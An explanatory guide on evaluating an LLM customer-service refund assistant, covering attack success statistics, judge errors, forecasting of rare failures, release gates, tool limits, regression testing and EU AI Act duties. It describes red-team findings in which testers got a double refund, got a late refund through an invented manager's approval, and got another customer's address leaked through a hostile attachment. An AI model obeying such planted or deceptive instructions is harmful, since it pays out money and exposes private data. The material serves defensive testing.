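These calculations treat each case as separate evidence, but several questions about the same passage of the policy may fail together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole papers instead of single pairs of comments, because comments on the same paper are related. The shop could do the same with passages of its policy.

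No interval corrects for test cases that are easier than real customers' messages.

### No successes in 300 attacks

When no attack succeeds, the observed rate is 0%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The shop can instead calculate how high the true rate could be before seeing no successes became unlikely. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, all 300 fail with probability (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a good approximation of this bound.

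The bound also assumes that the judge catches every success. If the judge misses 10% of them, the bound rises to 1.1%. If it misses 35 of every 48, as OpenAI Moderation did in the test by Wan and colleagues, the bound rises to about 3.7%.

A bigger problem is that the 300 attacks are not independent. They consist of ten variants of each of 30 goals, and variants of one goal tend to fail for the same reason. If the lookup tool refuses to return other customers' orders, for example, all ten requests for a stranger's address will fail, and the last nine add very little evidence. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the variants are independent and 1 if all ten always have the same result. For groups of m attacks, they divide the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the number of independent attacks that would be worth as much:

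| Correlation between variants | Divisor | 300 attacks are worth | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the true success rate could be more than five times the result of the simple calculation. That multiple is a rule of thumb, and the exact bound depends on how successes cluster. The beta-binomial, a common model, gives a bound of about 3.4% for the same correlation. Attacks that use the same technique on different goals may also be correlated, which would raise the bound further.

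The shop cannot estimate the correlation from this test, because all 300 results are identical. It could use results from an earlier version of the assistant that failed some of the attacks, or report the bounds for several correlations. For the next test, it could use 100 goals with three variants of each. At the same correlation of 0.5, those 300 attacks would be equivalent to 150 independent ones, and the bound would fall to 2%. Adding goals is therefore more useful than adding wordings, provided the shop cares about the added goals.

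These bounds apply only to attacks like the 300, which combine these 30 goals with these ten techniques, and not to new kinds of attack. The adaptive testers reached three of the same goals by other means. Running 3,000 more attacks from the same templates would have made the bound much tighter, but the list might still have lacked a polite second request for a refund on the same order.

Even for familiar attacks, a bound of 1% is not very reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying.

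### How many prompts it takes to see a rare failure

If an application fails on 0.01% of prompts, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure, since the chance with n prompts is 1 − 0.9999^n. In a footnote, IMDA estimates that detecting this failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per category of risk, which is too low. With 10,000 prompts the chance is 63%, so more than a third of such tests would miss the problem.

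The footnote's figure is the number of prompts that would contain one failure on average. For 95% confidence, the shop would need about 30,000 prompts. IMDA uses the figure to show that finding rare failures by brute force may be impractical. The correct figure is nine times as large, so the error does not weaken IMDA's advice.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

A shop choosing between two suppliers may see one report an attack success rate of 5% and the other 20%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives two conditions for comparing such figures. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. To check the first condition, the shop needs to know what counts as success, which attack goals the testers chose, what information and resources they had, and how they combined repeated attempts into one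 result.

The paper's main example is an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. The reported success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. GCG got one reply to each harmful request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight at each of 49 model settings, and submitted the most harmful-looking one for grading. A request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates can't show which attack is better.

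To test the effect of repetition alone, the researchers sent 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B without any attack technique and drew 50 replies to each, at a setting that makes replies more random. They counted a request as successful if any reply was harmful, and 83% succeeded. In an earlier study of the same model, the best attack scored 88% and many others scored below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, anyone who reports a best-of-many result for a new attack should also report the success rate from plain repetition.

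For the same reason, the shop should not compare the 0% from its stored attacks with the 10% of goals that the adaptive testers reached, or conclude that the assistant became less secure between the two tests.

The second condition can fail because of the requests or the judge. The 160 requests in the repetition test came from a published set of supposedly harmful prompts, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts on political activities, the researchers considered only one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine may score as highly vulnerable even though none of those prompts clearly breached the policy.

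A judge's errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ. In the paper's example, half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the judge grades 80% of the replies correctly for both. For the first system, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, and the researchers recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

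The judges that Wan and colleagues tested show the same effect. Based on their human labels, the success rate was 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it missed misinformation from Llama 3. With OpenAI Moderation, they were 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals. A buyer would therefore prefer Llama 3 if they relied on the HarmBench classifier, but Llama 2 if they relied on OpenAI Moderation.

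These conditions apply to rates, but a single confirmed success is useful even when they are not met. Even without a comparable success rate, the shop knows that it must fix the double refund.

### Forecasting failures that a small test does not show

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how bad the worst result will be when an application handles many more messages than its makers tested. The method uses each test message's chance of getting a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. A simple pass or fail doesn't record this chance. Two messages may both get a safe reply when tried once, even though one gets a harmful reply in 2% of repeats and the other in only 0.001%. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance by drawing many replies to the same message, or by using the probability that the model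 assigns to a particular harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues then use only the most dangerous messages, those with the ten highest probabilities in the test. They convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p) and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such messages are. The points tend to fall close to a straight line, as extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts for many distributions. They extend the line to estimate the highest probability among a much larger number of messages.

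For example, suppose one message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the logarithm gets a third closer to zero when the messages are ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, one message in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 4.6%, and one in 100,000 will have at least 13%. The shop could therefore use a test of 1,000 messages to estimate the risk from a message it is unlikely to see until it has served 100,000 customers.

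Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the probabilities and not just the highest, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

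Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make an application look safer than it is. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time. A tenfold error may be acceptable if the shop wants to know whether a failure will probably happen once a year or every day, but it is too large for choosing between two similar versions.

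Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would produce the key word more than half the time. The shop would probably have to sample replies too, since it cares about any false promise and not one particular sentence. With 1,000 messages and 100 replies to each, it would need 100,000 runs. At least ten of the messages would also have to produce a false promise at least once, because the method can't extrapolate from a probability of zero.

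The forecasts assume that the test messages and later messages come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by generating all the requests in the same way and dividing them at random. They suggest that developers could get representative messages from past use or a small trial. For the refund assistant, the method is therefore best suited to rare failures with honest customers, such as an invented promise in one of 50,000 replies. Even then, the shop would need a new forecast if it started selling different products or attracted different customers.

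This assumption fails when attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues did not study such attackers and leave open how accurate the forecasts would be against them. A forecast from the shop's 300 stored attacks could estimate the results of 30,000 more attacks of the same kind, but it could not have predicted the second refund.

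## Deciding whether to release

The refund assistant passed 94% of its ordinary test cases, and adaptive testers achieved 3 of 30 attack goals. The shop compares each result with conditions it set before testing. The assistant fails several of these conditions, so the shop has to choose between repairs, each of which makes some of the test results outdated.

### Why the shop should not average the two results

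If a manager averages the test results into one number, that number depends on how hard the testers tried to break the assistant. Averaging the 94% with the 90% of attack goals that the testers failed to reach gives 92%. Using the 300 stored attacks instead, all of which failed, would give the same assistant 97%.

Averaging also makes very different harms interchangeable. One of the 30 attack goals counts as much as about 13 of the 400 ordinary cases. If a new version handled 16 more ordinary cases correctly but let attackers achieve a fourth goal, its average would rise slightly, even if that goal was obtaining a customer's bank details.

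Expected loss in dollars is a better way to combine the results. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 refund requests a month. In 8 of the 80 refund cases, the assistant refunded a whole order instead of one item. At that rate, it would overpay about 100 customers a month, costing the shop $3,000 at $30 each. If the shop expects 20 attacks a month and all of them succeeded, it would lose another $2,000 at $100 each. The shop might therefore lose more to honest customers than to fraudsters, which would help it decide what to fix first. However, the shop has no dollar figure for a leaked address, and the number of attacks could grow quickly once a working method began to spread.

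### Thresholds and hard gates

A threshold is the passing mark for one measurement. IMDA advises organisations to set thresholds before testing, because it is tempting to lower the mark after seeing the result. They can still adjust a threshold later if they document the evidence. For example, the shop could tolerate more mistakes in the assistant's proposed refunds if staff approved every payment.

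No single passing mark suits every application, so IMDA suggests comparing the application with people who do the same job, similar applications, the bare model or the previous version. Comparison with people works well for ordinary tasks, since the shop can give its staff the same 80 refund cases and see how many they get right. It works less well for attacks, because a trick that fools one employee may fail on the next but could fool the assistant in every chat a fraudster opens. Comparison with the bare model would not have revealed the double refund, since the bare model has no refund tool. A new version should be at least as safe as the old one, but a shop that checks nothing else could keep releasing versions with the same weakness.

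A hard gate blocks release after a single failure of a given kind. IMDA reserves hard gates for severe or irreversible harm, such as illegal content or dangerous replies about self-harm. In a stored test set, the threshold for these harms is zero failures, because developers can fix every failure they know about. An application can easily pass a gate if nobody tries very hard to break it, so the shop should specify the attack budget as part of the gate.

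The shop's conditions and the first results might look like this:

| Condition | Kind | First result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of ordinary cases pass, even at the lower end of the confidence interval | Fixed threshold | 94%, with a lower end of about 92% | Yes |
| At least as many correct refunds as staff, who got 74 of 80 right | Comparison with people | 69 of 80 | No |
| The filter blocks at most 5% of harmless counterparts | Fixed threshold | 2% | Yes |
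| Nobody obtains another customer's personal data | Hard gate | Testers obtained an address | No |
| Nobody gets back more than they paid | Hard gate | Testers got a double refund | No |
| The assistant gives no dangerous or illegal advice | Hard gate | Testers got none | Yes |
| Any other trick costs at most $100 per account each month | Limit on damage | Late refunds of up to $100 on every order | No |

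Staff should also read the failed answers from each test the application passes. IMDA warns that an application can pass with 99% accuracy while the other 1% of its answers are dangerous. For example, the assistant failed five policy questions, and one of those answers could contain a false promise like the one Air Canada had to pay for.

### Litmus and its 95% threshold

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) built Litmus so that government agencies can test their LLM applications. According to IMDA, it offers 1,600 prompts in categories such as security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content. By default, an application passes if at least 95% of its responses are safe, though agencies can change this threshold. GovTech's product page, *Litmus*, describes the service as a proof of concept that teams can connect to their development software to find problems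 soon after a change.

On the full set, a 95% threshold allows 80 unsafe responses. But in high-stakes cases, such as harmful specialised advice or answers that could mislead citizens, even one failure needs to be investigated and fixed, whatever the overall score.

There are good reasons to use a percentage threshold. IMDA notes that most users mean no harm and are unlikely to try persistent or sophisticated attacks, and that perhaps no application can withstand every creative attack. If GovTech demanded 100%, teams could make their applications refuse more questions or drop the hardest prompts from the test. A percentage also lets many agencies share the same minimum, and a fall from 98% to 94% after an update is a useful warning.

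The argument against using the pass rate on attack prompts to decide whether to release is that attackers can retry. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Adding easy prompts to the test set would also raise the pass rate without making the application safer.

The refund assistant would easily pass a 95% threshold, since it resisted all 300 stored attacks. Even if the shop added the three successful attacks to the set and repaired nothing, the assistant would still score 99%. A percentage threshold therefore suits harms that matter mainly when they are frequent, such as rude replies, but not harms that matter even once, such as leaked addresses. Litmus's rule about single failures covers these, but only if the agency has correctly identified its high-stakes categories.

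### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that defences such as cleaning the input or training a model to prioritise some instructions can reduce the risk from untrusted text but cannot eliminate it. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will make the model produce it. They therefore advise assuming that untrusted text can make a model produce any output. Before release, the shop should ask what the worst possible call to each tool would do, as well as how likely that call is.

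The late refund relied on an invented manager's approval. Suppose better instructions cut this trick's success rate from 25% to 5%. A fraudster who tries ten times would then have a 40% chance of at least one refund instead of 94%, but 50 attempts would raise it to 92%. If the refund tool's code instead limits each account to $100 of automatic refunds a month and passes anything above that to staff, the fraudster can get no more than $100 a month per account without staff approval, however many messages they send.

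Someone with 50 accounts could still take $5,000. The shop could add a daily limit across all customers, but a fraudster might then use it up and leave honest customers waiting for staff, so limits like these need testing too.

Microsoft's team saw both kinds of protection in the video-processing application with the outdated component. The developers replaced the component with a secure version, which removed the known flaw. They also cut it off from the internal network, which would limit the damage if someone found another flaw in it.

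This approach works best for actions. A false promise does harm as soon as a customer relies on it, and limiting the tools won't prevent that. The shop can only make such promises less common, for example by having a program check any amount or deadline in a reply against the policy, and budget for honouring the rest. Links are easier to control. If a program removes every link that leads outside the shop's website, the model cannot link customers to a fake payment page, even if it follows instructions in a hostile gift message.

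### Four responses to the three attacks

**A stricter filter** might catch the hostile attachment that got the application to reveal another customer's address. It would do little to prevent the double refund, and it would block more requests from honest customers.

**Narrower permissions** would stop all three attacks. The lookup tool would return only the logged-in customer's orders. The refund tool would require the name of the item, refund only its price, count earlier refunds and check the delivery date. It would accept a late return only if staff had recorded an approval on the order. These rules are ordinary code, so programmers can test them in the usual way. However, gift recipients could no longer ask about a friend's order.

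**Human approval** of every refund would take about 50 hours a month, at three minutes for each of 1,000 requests. Approving only late returns and second refunds on an order, perhaps 100 requests, would take five hours. People who approve almost everything may stop looking closely. If they see only the assistant's summary, the invented manager's approval could also fool them, so they need to see the order record. Approving refunds would not stop the address leak, because the address appears in a chat reply.

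**Delaying release** gives developers time to make the other changes while staff continue to handle requests. The shop could also delay only the risky part by releasing an assistant that answers policy questions and leaving refunds to staff. For high-risk uses, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) suggests a shadow deployment, in which the application processes real requests but nobody acts on its outputs.

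| Response | Attacks it should stop | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter | Perhaps the address leak | Harmless counterparts, ordinary cases with attachments, and a new adaptive search |
| Narrower permissions | All three | Tests of the tools' code, refund and order cases, harmless counterparts, and a new adaptive search for money and data |
| Human approval | The double refund and the late refund, if staff check the record | Refund cases, plus known bad refunds mixed into the queue to see how many staff catch |
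| Delay | None by itself | Whatever the repairs require, and a full run if the model or policy has changed in the meantime |

The shop cannot release the version it tested because that version failed two hard gates. It chooses narrower permissions, the monthly limit and human approval of late returns, and postpones release by two weeks to make and test the changes. It leaves the filter as it is.

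In the second test, the assistant handles 75 of the 80 refund cases correctly, one more than the staff. The new rules fix the eight whole-order refunds but cause the assistant to reject two valid ones. It also now fails two questions from gift recipients. Overall, the assistant passes 380 of 400 cases, or 95%. The shop also checks the result on the cases it had held back.

The three old attacks fail in all 60 repeats. A new adaptive search with the same budget achieves one attack goal, getting the application to promise free express delivery on a replacement. Honouring the promise would cost the shop $8. Staff arrange every replacement and would notice a customer who made repeated claims, so the damage stays within the shop's limit.

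All the conditions are now met, and the shop releases the assistant to 5% of its customers. It decides in advance to turn off refunds if any personal data leaks or if wrong payments exceed $500 in a week. Zhou likewise recommends limiting rollouts and setting stopping criteria beforehand.

### Turning discovered attacks into regression tests

Zhou's framework, which draws partly on experience with a help assistant in clinical research software, divides attack testing into two stages. Testers first look for any input that makes the application break its rules. They then rank the successful attacks and turn some of them into regression tests, which anyone can repeat to check that a fault has not come back.

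For the double refund, the shop saves an order for one $35 kettle with a refund already paid, and the four messages that the tester sent. The test fails if the database shows more than $35 in total refunds. The shop should store the harmless counterpart, about the broken toaster, with this test so that developers can't pass by blocking every second refund.

Attacks that work only some of the time need to be tested more than once. If a repair did nothing and the late refund attack still worked a quarter of the time, a single run would have a 75% chance of missing it. Eleven runs would have a 96% chance of showing the attack succeed at least once.

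Long conversations are harder to reuse as tests. The address leak took 64 messages, many of them written in response to the assistant's replies. If an update changes those replies, the stored messages may no longer make sense. The shop can keep the final version of the hostile document as a fixed test and have the adaptive tester try for the same goal again, with the old conversation as a starting point.

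Zhou recommends collecting the most valuable ordinary cases, harmful requests and past failures in a small, frozen regression suite. After a change, the team compares the results with the previous ones. The wording can differ, but a new factual error or a weaker refusal is a warning. Zhou also asks organisations to decide beforehand which results will block release and which will require further review, because good tests may otherwise not affect what the company does.

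This is sensible advice, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations. The framework also lacks specific thresholds.

### Which changes call for new tests

Zhou recommends running the regression suite automatically whenever a team changes the model or its supplier, the prompts, how retrieval ranks documents, or a large part of the documents. IMDA also recommends retesting when the team adds features, ways of interacting with users, or connections to other systems. Even when the team has changed nothing, IMDA recommends scheduled checks with a small set of cases.

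They differ on small changes to the system prompt. Zhou would allow a selection of the tests for minor edits, while IMDA advises rerunning the full set, because an instruction that fixes one fault can cause another. The shop's stored tests run overnight, so it can follow IMDA's advice at little cost and save its human testers for larger changes:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | All stored tests, a new adaptive search and a check of the judge |
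| Any edit to the system prompt | All stored tests |
| New retrieval settings or a rewritten policy | Retrieval tests, policy questions and attacks in planted documents, after updating the expected answers |
| A new tool or type of attachment | All stored tests, plus new attack goals and human testing |
| No known change | A small selection on a regular schedule |

A supplier's model update is the easiest change to miss, because it can change the assistant's behavior without anyone at the shop changing any code. If the supplier offers fixed, dated model versions, the shop should use one and test the next version before switching. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the shop should run its regression suite every day.

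### What companies have chosen to test

Companies that have published their tests focused on different risks. Resaro tested a Singapore Airlines search assistant that answers from documents. It considered how severe and likely each risk was, given existing safeguards, and then concentrated on inaccurate or incomplete answers (*Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*). AI Verify Foundation describes the first test of Changi Airport's chatbot, which concentrated on hostile prompts.

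CREX's application handles companies' sustainability reporting. CREX worried that users might push the application into reporting zero emissions and that confidential data might leak. IMDA reports that the company used these risks to plan its tests and safeguards.

These companies all took part in programmes that support testing, so they probably test more than most. Their choices also show that "tested before release" can mean a capability evaluation, a vulnerability test or both, so a buyer should ask which tests were done.

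### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed testing requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk. The current text of *Article 9*, published by the European Commission, requires providers of these systems to consider the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must test the systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and judge the remaining risk acceptable. IMDA also advises defining thresholds before testing.

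Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The article sets no minimum score, so a company has to justify its own threshold and has no official number to cite if a regulator disagrees. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

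These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Most systems released before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems that public authorities will use, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

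The refund assistant is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review's examples of Annex III uses are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The shop would need legal advice if it let the assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments, because that could count as credit assessment.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned the release of systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The amending regulation describes safeguards as adequate if they reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. The maker of an image generator would therefore need evidence from vulnerability tests, although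 the regulation does not set an acceptable attack success rate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework and a companion profile for generative AI, both voluntary. IMDA aligned its guidelines with them, especially with the first two parts of the framework's "Measure" function, which deal with choosing metrics and evaluating systems. A company that follows IMDA's steps will therefore have done some of the work NIST recommends.

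If the shop serves customers in the EU, it already has to tell them when they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to CX Network's *The EU AI Act compliance checklist for customer service teams*. The law firm COBALT confirms that the postponement did not affect the Act's transparency rules. The shop should add test cases for this disclosure, including one in which a customer asks whether the assistant is a person.
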